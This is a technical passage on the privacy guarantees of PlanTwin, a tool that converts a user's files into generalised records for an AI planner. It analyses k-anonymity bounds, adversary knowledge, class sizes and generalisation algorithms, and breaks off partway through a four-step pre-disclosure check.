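k-anonymity can lead to a δ of the differential-privacy kind, but only with extra randomness. In *On Sampling, Anonymization, and Differential Privacy* (2011), the data holder first draws a random sample of the records. It then generalises them by a rule chosen without looking at the data, and deletes any combination that fewer than k of them share. The resulting δ is a tail probability, roughly the chance that the sample happens to include an unusually large share of some group. It can be calculated from k, the sampling rate and ε.

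PlanTwin also fixes its record format in advance, but it neither samples the files nor deletes rare combinations. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their disclosure accounting provides no differential-privacy guarantee.

### What the theorem does not establish

Theorem 1 assumes that a file belongs to a class of at least k members, but PlanTwin doesn't check this. Local software could in principle count the members, because Yu and colleagues define the class over the objects in the user's own environment.

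The theorem also requires that the fields disclosed about the target stay within the disclosure budget. The proof doesn't use this condition, so the theorem would hold without it, but including it could give the impression that the budget guarantees k.

The folder of ten files shows why the budget can't replace a count of the files in each class. If the budget lets the agent reveal only one field about each file, and the agent reveals the kind, the record of vpn.conf is "configuration". No other file is a configuration file, so the class has one member and the bound is 100 per cent, even though the agent has kept within its budget. If the agent had revealed the age instead, the class would have had three members.

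Yu and colleagues say that the budget limits the disclosed fields and so enlarges the class. Withholding a field never makes a class smaller, but how much larger the class becomes depends on the files. Yu and colleagues need a separate theorem, with further assumptions, to connect the budget to the size of the class.

### The same name in movement data

The term "(k,δ)-anonymity" is much older than PlanTwin, and δ was originally a distance. *Never Walk Alone* (Abul, Bonchi and Nanni, 2008) introduced the term for publishing records of people's movements, such as GPS traces from cars. Replacing drivers' names with codes is not enough to protect them, because a car that makes the same journey almost every morning is probably going from the driver's home to work, and a telephone directory may list the driver's name at that home address.

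Ordinary k-anonymity works badly on such data because any position at any moment might help identify someone, which makes every position a quasi-identifier. Abul and colleagues tried a standard generalisation algorithm on a small set of truck journeys. It replaced 99.9 per cent of the points with the broadest possible category, which left nothing useful.

(k,δ)-anonymity uses the imprecision already in location data. To save power, a tracking device may report its position only when it is more than δ from the server's predicted position. Between reports, the server's record is accurate only to within δ. On a plot with time as the third dimension, the recorded path becomes a tube of radius δ, and the true path could be anywhere inside it.

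Abul and colleagues call two paths *co-localised* if they cover the same period and are never more than δ apart. A database is (k,δ)-anonymous if every path in it belongs to a set of at least k paths, each co-localised with all the others. Any k paths that fit inside the same tube of radius δ/2 meet this condition, because no two points in a circle of that radius are more than δ apart.

The method sorts similar paths into clusters of at least k, removes outliers, and then moves points just far enough to bring each cluster within the required distance. It publishes each remaining path separately, at its original level of detail. The justification is that objects moving within the same tube are indistinguishable from each other.

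### Why a shared tube does not give 1/k

Trujillo Rasua and Domingo-Ferrer (2013), in *On the privacy offered by (k,δ)-anonymity*, showed that this justification fails for every δ above zero. They repeat the proof in a survey, *Privacy in spatio-temporal databases*. They use the standard of *trajectory k-anonymity*, under which an adversary who knows something about a person's movements can link that person to the right published path with probability at most 1/k.

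Abul and colleagues did not specify what the adversary knows, so Trujillo-Rasua and Domingo-Ferrer had to supply a model. They assume the adversary has seen the person's true position, which differs from the recorded position by a random error of up to δ. They argue that anyone who accepts (k,δ)-anonymity must accept such errors, because its protection depends on them.

Their counterexample has two people, each with one recorded position. The positions are different but at most δ apart, so the database is (2,δ)-anonymous. The adversary has seen one of the two people somewhere within δ of that person's recorded position, and guesses that it was the person whose recorded position is nearer to the sighting.

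The guess is wrong only if the person was on the far side of the line midway between the two positions. That line misses the centre of the circle the person must have been in, so less than half of the circle lies beyond it. The adversary is therefore right more than half the time, and 2-anonymity fails. With k people, guessing the nearest position succeeds with probability greater than 1/k.

If every point in the circle is equally likely, the geometry determines the size of the advantage, which the proof does not give. The table also covers an adversary with several sightings of the same person, assuming that the errors in the sightings are independent and that the two paths stay the same distance apart.

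| Distance between the two paths | Correct after 1 sighting | After 5 sightings | After 20 sightings |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ/10 | 53% | 64% | 87% |
| δ/2 | 66% | 92% | over 99% |
| δ | 80% | over 99% | over 99% |

An adversary can tell the two people apart only from a sighting outside the area where the two circles overlap, because a sighting inside it fits both equally well. When the paths are close together, most sightings fall inside the overlap, and a 53 per cent success rate is arguably a small departure from 50. But movement data often covers hours or days, and an adversary with many sightings needs only one outside the overlap.

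Trujillo-Rasua and Domingo-Ferrer conclude that the method in *Never Walk Alone* and a successor, Wait for Me, provide trajectory k-anonymity only when δ is zero. Each published path must then be identical to at least k − 1 others, the requirement Abul and colleagues were trying to relax. *Privacy in trajectory micro-data publishing* (Fiore, Katsikouli and colleagues, 2019) likewise treats (k,δ)-anonymity as weaker than k-anonymity unless δ is zero.

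This refutation doesn't apply to PlanTwin, whose preprint doesn't cite the earlier definition. Records in a PlanTwin class are identical, so none is nearer than the others to what the adversary knows. The refutation would apply if someone counted similar records as members of the same class. Suppose the firm released the exact number of days since each file's last edit, and argued that salaries.docx at 5 days and redundancies.docx at 8 were close enough to protect each other. An operator who recalled that the redundancy list was edited about a week ago would pick the record with 8 days. If both records listed the last edit as "recent", that memory wouldn't help the operator choose between them.

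## What must be assumed about attribute distributions and the adversary's knowledge?

PlanTwin's bound, η/(η + k − 1), assumes that the members of a class were equally likely targets at the start, and that nothing the adversary learns favours one over another by more than a factor of η. Yu and colleagues state both assumptions in Theorem 1, but the list of assumptions at the end of their appendix omits the first. The data holder can't check either assumption by inspecting the records, because all the records in a class are the same.

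### Equal starting probabilities

Equal starting probabilities are plausible for ten near-identical log files, but less so when people ask for help with some files much more often than others. Suppose a class contains ten configuration files. One holds a website's main settings and accounts for half of all requests about the ten, while the other nine account for 5.6 per cent each. An adversary who knows this and always names the main settings file will be right 50 per cent of the time, rather than the 10 per cent expected if all ten files were equally likely.

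The bound needs only a small correction. Write ρ for the largest ratio between the starting probabilities of any two members. When those probabilities are equal, they cancel in Bayes' rule, which leaves the likelihoods L(x). When they are unequal, the rule compares the products P(x)L(x). The first factor differs between members by at most ρ and the second by at most η, so the products differ by at most ηρ. The rest of the proof is unchanged, with ηρ in place of η:

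P(the adversary names the target) ≤ ηρ ÷ (ηρ + k − 1).

In the example, ρ is 50 ÷ 5.6, or about 9. With no side information, η is 1 and the bound is 9/(9 + 9), or 50 per cent, as found above. If a clue also made the main settings file twice as likely as each of the others, the bound would be 18/27, or 67 per cent.

Multiplying η by ρ assumes that the starting probabilities and the side information favour the same document, which they may not. The board-meeting deadline favoured the redundancy list over the sick-leave list by five to one. Suppose users also ask about salaries twice as often as about either of the other documents. Then ηρ is 10, and the bound for the class of three is 83 per cent. But multiplying the two factors for each document gives 0.5 for redundancies, 0.5 for salaries and 0.1 for sick leave, so the operator's best guess is right only 45 per cent of the time. A data holder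 who can estimate these products should use the largest ratio between them, which is 5 here and gives a bound of 71 per cent.

The 50 per cent in the first example is an average over the possible targets. An adversary who always names the main settings file is right whenever that file is the target and wrong otherwise. The risk to a particular file therefore depends on whether it is the one an outsider would guess.

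An adversary may be able to learn unequal odds from the release itself. *Individual Privacy vs Population Privacy* (2010) describes such an attack, which Kifer devised for tables that list each group's people and diseases without linking the two. If groups with more old people also have more heart disease, the adversary can learn that pattern from the whole table and use it to match people to diseases within each group. More generally, Wong (2011) points out that the patterns that keep an anonymised table useful can also help an adversary. An AI operator with many customers could similarly learn which kinds of file usually prompt which requests.

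### Facts that rule candidates out

If a fact rules out even one member of the class, η becomes infinite and the bound rises to 100 per cent, however large the class is.

The remedy is to remove the excluded members and recalculate the class size and η from those that remain. If the deadline ruled out the sick-leave list, two documents would remain, with likelihoods of 0.5 and 0.25. The class size and η would both be 2, and the bound would be 67 per cent.

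*Worst-Case Background Knowledge for Privacy-Preserving Data Publishing* (Martin, Kifer and colleagues, 2007) shows how quickly an adversary can learn someone's disease by ruling out alternatives. Alice knows that her neighbour Ed is one of five men in a group of hospital records. Two have flu, two have lung cancer and one has mumps, so the chance that Ed has lung cancer is two in five. Alice remembers that Ed had mumps as a child and is very unlikely to catch it again, which raises the chance to one in two. If she then finds out that he doesn't have flu, she can be certain he has lung cancer. The same arithmetic applies when an adversary excludes people instead of diseases.

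Knowledge about other people can have the same effect. In an example from Soria Comas, Alice works in a hospital and knows nothing about Bob's illness, but she has met several of the patients who share his postcode, sex and age. She can recognise their rows by their diseases, which leaves fewer rows that could be Bob's. In an agent's session, the results of earlier steps can also narrow the candidates. If the planner asks for a check on one of four recent code files and the result mentions an invoice total, the file is unlikely to be login.py.

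A data holder who expects the adversary to exclude up to e members can add e to the minimum class size. For a cap of 10 per cent and an η of 5, the minimum was 46, so allowing for four exclusions raises it to 50.

The same remedy works for members that are merely very unlikely. Suppose eight files in a class of ten are equally likely and the other two are each a hundred times less likely. With all ten included, η is 100 and the bound is 92 per cent. Without the two unlikely files, η is 1, the class size is 8 and the bound is 12.5 per cent, which is very close to the adversary's real chance. The new bound is still valid because removing terms from the sum in Bayes' rule can only raise the calculated probability of the best guess. A data holder can remove any number of the least likely members and use the lowest bound that results.

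### Even odds within a class and even class sizes

Equal likelihood within a class does not imply that objects are spread evenly over the possible records. Suppose 1,000 files can produce 20 different records. If the files were spread evenly, each class would have 50 members and a nominal risk of 2 per cent. In practice, 600 files might share one record while another record fits only one file.

Theorem 1 requires the correct size of the target's class, but it doesn't require objects to be spread evenly across the possible records. Estimating that size by dividing the number of objects by the number of possible records does assume an even spread, and the estimate will be too high for the objects that most need protection. Counting the files in the class corrects this error, but it doesn't show whether some of them are more likely to be the target than others, since a class of 50 may still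 contain one file that everyone asks about.

A separate theorem by Yu and colleagues, on linking records across sessions, does assume that all records are equally common. The theorem limits how many times more likely an adversary is to declare a match when two records describe the same object than when they describe different ones. With 20 equally common records, the limit is 20. If the rarest record describes only one object in 1,000, the limit rises to 1,000, because two unrelated objects would hardly ever share it. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this in a remark after the proof.

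### Formal limits on the adversary's knowledge

Every guarantee of this kind depends on some limit on what the adversary knows. Martin and colleagues point out that someone who knows the disease of every patient except Bob will learn Bob's disease from any release that groups the patients and lists each group's diseases.

*Toward Evaluating Re-identification Risks in the Local Privacy Model* (2020) distinguishes a maximum-knowledge adversary, who already has the original data, from a partial-knowledge adversary, who has only related information, such as places the target has mentioned on social media. It notes that the maximum-knowledge case may be unrealistic. *Assessing the risk of re-identification arising from an attack on anonymised data* (2022) assumes an adversary between these two, who knows all of a patient's quasi-identifiers but none of the sensitive information.

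Martin and colleagues instead limit the number of facts the adversary knows. Each fact is an "if–then" statement about people's sensitive values. For example, Charlie and Hannah are a married couple in hospital, and the adversary, Alice, reasons that if Hannah has flu, Charlie does too. They are in separate groups of five, each with two cases of flu, so without that fact the chance that Charlie has flu is 40 per cent. The fact rules out the case where Hannah has flu and Charlie doesn't, which had a probability of 6/25. The remaining cases have a total probability of 19/25, and those where Charlie has flu account for 10/25, so his chance rises to 10/19, or 53 per cent.

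Martin and colleagues prove that enough such statements can express anything an adversary might know about the table, provided the adversary already knows who is in each group. They also give an efficient algorithm for finding the greatest damage that any given number of statements could do, even though calculating the damage from one particular set can be intractable. The algorithm works because there is always a worst-case set in which every statement has the same conclusion.

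A data holder can use the algorithm to promise that an adversary who knows at most, say, three facts will have less than a chosen probability of guessing anyone's disease. The method can handle exclusions, which make η infinite. But it cannot represent a weak hint like the deadline, because its facts are either true or false, and it assumes that all possibilities consistent with those facts are equally likely. It limits what the adversary learns about people whose group is already known, but not the adversary's ability to match a record to a person. It is also hard to say how many "if–then" statements a neighbour or an AI company knows.

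*The Boundary Between Privacy and Utility in Data Anonymization* (Rastogi, Suciu and Hong, 2006) assumes that, for every record that might be in the data, such as "Joe, 21, Indian, scored 82", the adversary either is certain that it is there or gives it a probability of at most d. In its method, the data holder deletes some real records at random and adds random fake ones.

Let n be the number of real records and m the number of possible ones. An adversary with no particular knowledge would give each possible record a probability of n/m. Rastogi and colleagues prove that if d is at most a fixed multiple of n/m, and the adversary treats the records as independent, their method can keep every updated belief below a chosen ceiling and still answer questions about large groups accurately. No method can do both if d can reach the order of n/√m. The same is true even when d is n/m if the adversary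 may know arbitrary connections between records, such as that two brothers probably have the same disease.

The method was tested on n = 30,162 census records, with m = about 648 million possible records. The test allowed for an adversary whose beliefs were up to ten times as strong as n/m and set the ceiling at 20 per cent. With these settings, the release would contain about 15,000 real records and 616,000 fake ones. A statistician can correct for the fakes because the data holder publishes the rates of deletion and insertion, but a cloud planner would spend most of its time on fake files.

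Rastogi and colleagues also show why small values of d don't protect a k-anonymous table. Joe is in a group of three people who scored 99, 97 and 82. An adversary who thinks Joe is a weak student will conclude that he scored 82. Before seeing the table, the adversary may have given every possible score a tiny probability, but a score with a probability of 0.04 per cent is still 400 times as likely as one with 0.0001 per cent. What the adversary can infer within a class depends on this ratio, ρ, and limiting the individual probabilities doesn't limit it.

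### Has anyone measured η?

Yu and colleagues give no value for η, and there appears to be no published measurement of it for any AI service. It is hard to measure because it is a maximum over everything the adversary might learn. An experiment can establish a lower bound on η, but not an upper bound.

Rearranging the bound gives that minimum. If an adversary picks the right member from classes of size k with success rate s, then

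ηρ ≥ s(k − 1) ÷ (1 − s).

A firm could test the combined ratio on past sessions by giving a model the transcript and the names of the files in the class, then asking which file the session was about. If the model were right 30 per cent of the time with classes of ten, the combined ratio would be at least 3.9. Since the test reveals the names, the firm would have to use a model on its own machines, which might contain less relevant information than the operator's.

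The nearest published evidence is *AgentDoxx*, in which Wen and Li (2026) tested whether AI models could identify real people from artificial interviews with the names removed. They generated the 822 interviews from public information about people who had introduced themselves on the Reddit forum r/IAmA. Without web search, three open-weight models named the right person in 15 to 28 per cent of interviews, while the older GPT-4.1 Mini did so in 2.8 per cent. With web search, the five best set-ups did so in 47 to 48 per cent.

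These figures can't be converted into η because a success rate depends both on how few people fit the interview and on how strongly the model favours one of them, and Wen and Li did not count the people who fit. The interviews also contain far more detail than a PlanTwin record, and the people in them had all put information about themselves online. The study does show that η depends on the recipient, and that a model with web search can add to its side information after it receives the data. It also suggests that some targets are much more exposed than the average success rate indicates. Without search, more than 93 per cent of two models' high-confidence identifications were correct.

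For software, the main concern is that a model may have seen the files during training. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tested this with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from popular public projects. They gave models a task's identifier and parts of the problem description, but no files. Human experts checked the answers for details that weren't in the prompt. Every model showed clear signs of recall on more than 65 per cent of the tasks, and recalled specific code changes or tests on more than 18 per cent.

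Such recall could make η very large. A firm's private code is less likely to be in the training data, and PlanTwin withholds the names that may trigger recall. When Chen and colleagues disguised the projects without changing what the code did, the models solved 6 to 14 percentage points fewer tasks. Renaming files and functions had the largest effect of any single change. The disguises did not lower the success rate on tasks newer than the models, which suggests that the models had been relying partly on memory. Nobody has tested how much a model can recall from a generalised record alone.

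### Is bounded knowledge a realistic assumption?

Rastogi and colleagues defend the assumption by noting that organisations often publish anonymised data at a risk they consider acceptable. They argue that a theory in which an all-knowing adversary makes useful anonymisation impossible must therefore be too general. Yu and colleagues likewise aim only to limit exposure to an adversary with "realistic auxiliary knowledge". Legal tests are similarly limited. The European test covers means "reasonably likely to be used", and the American law on student records, cited by Cohen (2022) in *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses*, protects only against people without "personal knowledge of the relevant circumstances". Defenders of k-anonymity add that experts are good at judging what information is available elsewhere.

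Critics reply that the data holder cannot verify such a judgement. *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) lists the web, public records and knowledge of the subject among the sources an adversary may use, and the data holder controls none of these.

Cohen examined a flawed release by Harvard and MIT, which published records of 476,532 students on their online learning platform, EdX. Specialists in statistics and computer science oversaw the work, which was meant to make the records 5-anonymous for the quasi-identifiers the publishers chose. The release did not meet even that standard, because 753 students shared their combination of courses with fewer than four others. Cohen counted how many students would be unique to three ordinary adversaries. Many records lack a birth year or other detail, so the last column counts only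 students who would be unique whatever the missing values were.

| Adversary | What the adversary knows | Unique students | Still unique allowing for missing values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospective employer | Sex, birth year, location, education and certificates earned | 5,542 | 732 |
| Casual acquaintance | Sex, birth year, location and courses taken | 31,797 | 7,108 |
| Classmate | Number of forum posts in each course | 120 | 120 |

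The publishers knew that classmates could see forum posts, but they didn't consider that someone could combine a student's post counts across several courses. The limit in the student-records law might excuse them for not guarding against the acquaintance, who has personal knowledge, but hardly for not guarding against the employer, who can find the same facts on LinkedIn. Cohen used LinkedIn to identify three students, with an estimated confidence of 90 to 95 per cent.

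Some data holders test their assumptions by attacking their own data. *Privacy, ethics, and data access* (2018) describes how the organisers of a research competition based on a survey of American families did this before releasing the data. They asked who might have both the skill and the outside information to identify a family, and found that a few variables, especially precise ones such as age, made identification much easier.

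The defenders are right that some limit is necessary, but the EdX case shows that experts can misjudge even everyday knowledge. An AI operator's knowledge is harder to judge than an employer's or a classmate's, because only the operator knows what was in the training data and what it has kept from earlier sessions. Calculating the bound for several values of η is therefore safer than relying on one. A class of 46 has a bound of 10 per cent if η is 5, but 31 per cent if η is 20.

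## How does generalising the schema set the size of the anonymity set?

An object's anonymity set is the group of objects with identical records. Its size depends on the fields in the schema, the number of values each field allows, and how the real objects are distributed over those values. PlanTwin applies one fixed schema without counting the objects in each resulting set. Older programs for publishing tables merge categories and recount until every set has at least k members.

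### Splitting and joining classes

The target's equivalence class contains every file that matches it on the disclosed fields, so it can change when the software discloses another field or merges categories. LeFevre, DeWitt and Ramakrishnan (2005) prove in *Incognito* that adding a field can split classes but never join them. Files that already differ will still differ, while files that matched may have different values in the new field. The paper also proves that merging categories can join classes but never split them, because files that had the same value before the merger still have the same value after it. The size of a merged class is the sum of the sizes of the original classes, so a program can calculate the new counts without rereading the files.

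Merging two values of one field may not enlarge an object's anonymity set if the object also differs from the others in another field. In the folder of ten files, vpn.conf differs from the two old documents in both kind and contents. If the firm only merges configuration files with documents, the password still sets vpn.conf apart. If it only removes the contents field, the file's kind still sets it apart. The firm has to do both to put vpn.conf in a class of three.

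### PlanTwin's four stages

PlanTwin turns each file into a record in four stages, all on the user's machine.

1. **Extract.** Fixed rules, or optionally a small language model, work out what kind of object the file is, what role it plays and what a planner could do with it, such as compare or summarise it.
2. **Redact.** Pattern-matching rules remove names, email addresses, file paths, keys and other obvious identifiers.
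3. **Generalise.** Broad categories replace exact values. A file size becomes small, medium or large, and a count becomes one, few or many.
4. **Project.** The software puts the result into a fixed set of fields, which have no room for file names or free text.

As a sample, Yu and colleagues give the record of a requirements document:

| Field | Value in the sample | Permitted values |
|---|---|---|
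| Kind | document | code file, log stream, structured record, configuration, secret container, document |
| Semantic class | requirements specification | a list of roles, such as "authentication module" |
| Sensitivity | restricted | low, restricted, high |
| Freshness | recent | today, recent, stale |
| Size | medium | small, medium, large |
| Contains | tables, dates, constraints | any combination of content tags |
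| Usable for | compare, extract constraints | any combination of usability tags |
| Confidence | 0.86 | a number |

The confidence score is the only field that stage 3 leaves exact. Yu and colleagues don't use the confidence score or the size field in their proofs, although both appear in the sample. An exact score can split the objects into very small groups. It helps with matching only if the operator can predict it, but an operator with a copy of a public file could run the same extraction rules on that file and compare the scores.

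Yu and colleagues tested the pipeline with some stages removed. Without generalisation, the plans were only 0.2 per cent better, and still no planted secret reached the planner. The test didn't measure class sizes, so it doesn't show how much anonymity generalisation adds. It suggests that planners gain very little from exact values. If so, even broader categories might not make the plans much worse.

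### A thousand objects

Suppose a firm has 1,000 objects, and each is equally likely to have any of the M possible records, independently of the others. The chance that no object has a particular record is (1 − 1/M)^1000, so

expected number of classes = M × [1 − (1 − 1/M)^1000].

Dividing the expected number of occupied classes by 1,000 gives the average success rate of an adversary whose target is drawn at random. The chance that an object is alone in its class is (1 − 1/M)^999, since all 999 others must have records different from its own.

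The table starts with three of PlanTwin's fields and adds two more. Yu and colleagues don't state the number of semantic classes, so the figure of 20 is an assumption.

| Fields disclosed | Possible records | Objects alone in their class | Objects in classes smaller than five | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind, freshness and sensitivity | 6 × 3 × 3 = 54 | none | none | 5.4% |
| The same, plus size | 54 × 3 = 162 | 0.2% | 14% | 16% |
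| The same, plus semantic class | 162 × 20 = 3,240 | 73% | nearly all | 86% |

With 54 possible records, the average class has between 18 and 19 members, and the smallest will usually have about ten. With 162, the average is still about six, but one object in seven is in a class smaller than five. Even though all records are equally likely, some classes are much smaller than others by chance. With 3,240, there are more possible records than objects, and most objects are alone in their class.

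The schema alone does not determine k, because class sizes also depend on the number of objects. With 3,240 equally likely records, a firm would need about 32,500 objects for 99 per cent of them to be in classes of at least five. The same software therefore protects someone with 300 files much less than someone with 300,000.

### Common and rare records

Real files are not spread evenly. Suppose the 1,000 objects have the following mix of values, and the three fields are still independent:

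| Field | Share of objects with each value |
|---|---|
| Kind | code 60%, documents 20%, logs 10%, structured records 6%, configuration 3%, secret containers 1% |
| Freshness | stale 60%, recent 30%, today 10% |
| Sensitivity | low 80%, restricted 15%, high 5% |

The most common record, a stale code file of low sensitivity, now matches about 288 objects. Only about 43 of the 54 possible records occur, so the average re-identification success rate falls from 5.4 to 4.3 per cent. But about seven objects are alone in their class, and 37 are in classes smaller than five. With the even spread, almost no objects were in classes that small.

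Most of the exposed objects are of rare kinds. About six of the ten secret containers, which hold items such as keys and passwords, are in classes smaller than five, compared with two or three of the 600 code files. The uneven spread exposes the files that most need protection, but a user who looked only at the average would think it had improved privacy.

For a given number of possible records, the expected average re-identification success is highest when objects are spread evenly across those records. The calculation for 1,000 evenly spread objects is therefore a cautious estimate of the average risk, but it may understate the risk to a rare object.

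Correlation between fields also reduces the number of possible records that occur. For example, an authentication module is always a code file, so the kind may add no information once the planner knows the semantic class. If each of the 20 semantic classes belonged to a single kind, the 3,240 possible records would shrink to 20 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 540. If objects were spread evenly over those 540, average success would be 46 per cent instead of 86, and 16 per cent of objects would be unique instead of 73.

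An object with an unusual combination of attributes is easier to re-identify. For example, if nearly all secret containers are highly sensitive, one marked "low" may be the only one of its type, even though many other objects have low sensitivity.

### Tags and links

PlanTwin's two tag fields allow any combination of tags, whereas fields such as kind allow only one value. Each tag is in effect a separate yes/no field, so it doubles the number of possible records. Ten tags multiply the 54 combinations of kind, freshness and sensitivity by 2^10, or 1,024, giving 55,296 possible records. If 1,000 objects were distributed uniformly at random over these records, about 98 per cent would be unique.

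In practice most tags will be uncommon, which protects objects that have none. Suppose each of ten independent tags applies to 5 per cent of the objects, and the planner sees only the tags. Of 1,000 objects, about 600 have no tags and so have identical records. An object with one tag shares its record with about 31 others on average. An object with two tags shares its record with between one and two others on average, and an object with three tags has a 92 per cent chance of being unique.

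*Privacy-preserving Anonymization of Set-valued Data* (Terrovitis, Mamoulis and Kalnis, 2008) proposes a weaker standard for data of this kind. In its example, a supermarket publishes its customers' baskets without names. Jim has seen brie, scissors and a light bulb at the top of his neighbour Bob's shopping bag. If only one published basket contains all three, Jim can find out what else Bob bought.

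*k^m-anonymity* requires that any set of up to m items found in one basket be found in at least k baskets. With m = 3 and k = 5, Jim would have at least five baskets to choose from. The supermarket meets this requirement by merging items, such as listing skimmed and full-fat milk as "milk". The baskets can still all be different, which ordinary k-anonymity would not allow.

The weaker standard suits an adversary who knows only a few of the target's tags. An operator with a copy of a public file might be able to work out which tags the file has and which it lacks. In that case, only other files with exactly the same tags protect it.

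The links PlanTwin shows between objects can also split a class whose members have identical fields. Suppose export.py is the only program in the folder that uses the settings in vpn.conf. If the planner receives that link, the class of four recent code files splits into one that depends on an old configuration file containing a password and three that don't. An operator who knows which program uses the VPN can then identify export.py.

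Links also make the number of possible patterns grow quickly. Recording only whether an object links to each of the six kinds of object gives 2^6 = 64 patterns, and including the types of link, their number and the records at the other end gives many more. An object with an unusual record can also make its neighbours easier to recognise, as vpn.conf does for export.py. Yu and colleagues call relational structure "highly identifying" and give a link a higher field cost than any single field or tag. To include links in a class count, a program would have to compare each object's links as well as its own fields.

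### Why more fields eventually defeat k-anonymity

Even in a population as large as the world's, a record with many fields is unlikely to fit more than one person. In *On k-Anonymity and the Curse of Dimensionality*, Aggarwal (2005) assumes that the fields are independent and that each has two equally common values, so d fields give 2^d possible records. He calculates the chance that a record fitting at least one person also fits another, which is what 2-anonymity requires.

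For a population of 6 billion, the formula gives a single record a 98 per cent chance of being 2-anonymous with 30 fields, 54 per cent with 32 and about 8 per cent with 35. For 300 million people, roughly the population of the United States at the time, the chance drops to similar levels with about four fewer fields. A whole dataset is 2-anonymous only if every record in it is.

Each additional independent field that splits the objects evenly in two doubles the number of objects needed to keep the classes the same size. A firm with 1,000 files can therefore release far fewer such fields than a country can before its classes become too small to hide individual records. Ten such fields allow 1,024 possible records, and re-identification of the firm's files then succeeds 64 per cent of the time on average.

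Grouping similar people instead of using fixed ranges has the same problem. Aggarwal proves that, under similar assumptions, a person's nearest and farthest neighbours become almost equally distant as the number of fields grows. Even a group of two people must then cover nearly as wide a range of values as the whole dataset, so a description that fits both gives very little information about either.

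He also tested data with related fields. In one experiment, 10,000 artificial records formed one to ten clusters. With more clusters, more records matched at least one other record, but with over 45 two-valued fields almost every record was unique. In artificial shopping data, the share of customers who matched at least one other customer fell sharply when an adversary could use as few as 15 to 20 items.

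*Towards Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality for High-Dimensional Privacy* (2014) accepts the theory but argues that completely independent fields rarely occur in practice. It proposes a method that uses the relationships between fields, and reports significant improvements over earlier methods. Correlation makes real data easier to protect, as with semantic class and kind, but Aggarwal's clustered data suggests that it often only raises the number of fields a dataset can support.

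*(k,ε)-Anonymity* (2017) applies two standard algorithms to three real datasets and finds that they must generalise more with each added quasi-identifier, which leaves less detail in the release. A data holder who needs precise values must accept a smaller k or remove some fields.

### Generalising until every class reaches k

Programs that count matching records can use broader categories when a record turns out to be rare. For each field, they need a *generalisation hierarchy*, a chain of increasingly broad categories that ends with one covering everything. A ZIP code might go from 94142 to 9414* and then to 941**. "Divorced" might become "been married" and then "not released". PlanTwin's dates have only one step, and the software converts every file's exact time to one of three freshness levels.

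Datafly, which Latanya Sweeney developed in 1997 and 1998, counts the rows that share each combination of quasi-identifiers. If more than k rows are in groups smaller than k, it generalises the field with the most distinct values and counts again. Once no more than k such rows are left, it suppresses them. Sweeney (2002), in *Achieving k-Anonymity Privacy Protection Using Generalization and Suppression*, shows that this method can distort the data more than necessary.

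Suppressing (deleting) a few unusual rows can preserve much of the detail in the others, because keeping those rows would mean using broader categories for every row. The survey chapter *k-Anonymity*, by Ciriani, De Capitani di Vimercati and colleagues, gives an example with nine patients. The table below uses only the patients' race and ZIP code, and shows how many rows the data holder must delete to make the rest 2-anonymous.

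| Race | ZIP code | Rows to delete |
|---|---|---|
| kept | five digits | 6 |
| removed | five digits | 2 |
| kept | four digits | 2 |
| removed | four digits | 0 |
| kept | three digits | 0 |

If the data holder is willing to leave two patients out of the release, it can keep either the full ZIP codes or race and a four-digit ZIP code. The better choice depends on how the data will be used. A study of local pollution might need the full ZIP codes, while a study of unequal treatment might need race.

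*Incognito*, by LeFevre and colleagues, finds every combination of levels that reaches k, so the data holder can choose the most useful one. It saves time by checking single fields first. In the example, two of the five-digit ZIP codes occur only once. Adding fields can never enlarge a class, so no combination that includes the full ZIP code can be 2-anonymous unless the data holder deletes rows, and Incognito can skip them all. On two real databases, it was up to ten times as fast as earlier algorithms.

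Incognito applies the same level of generalisation to a whole column. *Mondrian Multidimensional K-Anonymity* (LeFevre, DeWitt and Ramakrishnan, 2006) describes a more flexible method. It starts with all the rows in one group and repeatedly splits groups in two, on one field at a time, as long as both parts have at least k rows. It can therefore use narrow ranges where there are many similar rows and wide ones elsewhere. In a table of six patients, it gives a 25-year-old man the age range 25–26 and a woman of the same age 25–27, while a method that uses the same ranges for the whole table has to give everyone 25–28.

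The method also keeps classes from growing much larger than necessary. When no permitted cut remains, each class has at most 2d(k − 1) + m rows, where d is the number of fields and m is the number of rows that share the most common original combination of values. With three fields and k = 5, the limit is 24 + m. If the whole table must use the same ranges, the largest class can grow in proportion to the table.

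A fixed schema guarantees no minimum class size, but it has advantages for an AI agent. The planner can learn once what "recent" means, and a file's description doesn't change when someone adds or deletes other files.

LeFevre and colleagues assume that the data holder publishes only one version of the table, and warn that publishing several can let people infer more. For example, a program that recalculated its ranges every day might describe a file as 1–10 kilobytes on Monday and 8–20 on Tuesday. An operator who recognised it as the same file would know its size was between 8 and 10 kilobytes. A fixed list of categories avoids this problem, and the data holder can still count the files in each category.

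### How hard is it to find the best categories?

Meyerson and Williams (2004) prove in *On the Complexity of Optimal K-Anonymity* that finding the fewest entries to blank out to make a table k-anonymous is *NP-hard* for k of 3 or more, so no known method solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the table. For k = 3, they show that a fast method would also solve a matching problem known to be hard, in which teams must be chosen from a list of permitted teams of three so that everyone is in exactly one. Finding the fewest whole fields to remove is also NP-hard.

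Finding an optimal k-anonymous table becomes computationally hard at k = 3. *Resolving the Complexity of Some Data Privacy Problems* (2010) proves that a polynomial-time method exists for 2-anonymity with any generalisation hierarchy. For larger k, Meyerson and Williams give an approximation that blanks out at most 3k(1 + ln 2k) times the minimum. For k = 5 that is about 50 times the minimum, so this bound alone doesn't guarantee a useful table.

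These results concern finding the best way to reach k, while checking whether a release has reached it takes a single count. Ciriani and colleagues also point out that the running time of the exact algorithms grows exponentially with the number of quasi-identifiers, so they are practical for tables with many rows but few fields. If a firm allowed three levels of detail for each of four fields, there would be 3^4 = 81 settings to test. Adding ten tags, each either kept or removed, would raise that to 82,944, which a computer could still test on a few thousand files.

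### A check to run before sending

The local software could run a basic check in four steps before it discloses anything.

1. **Choose the pool.** Count only the objects that the operator cannot already rule out. If the user's request mentions the tax folder, files elsewhere provide no cover. Count several copies of the same file as one object.
2. **Count the classes.** Group the objects by every field that the operator has already seen or is about to see. In a database this takes one query, which LeFevre and colleagues give as a COUNT with a GROUP BY clause.
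3. **Find the smallest class among the records to be sent.** Compare it with the k required for an acceptable risk, including an allowance for side information.
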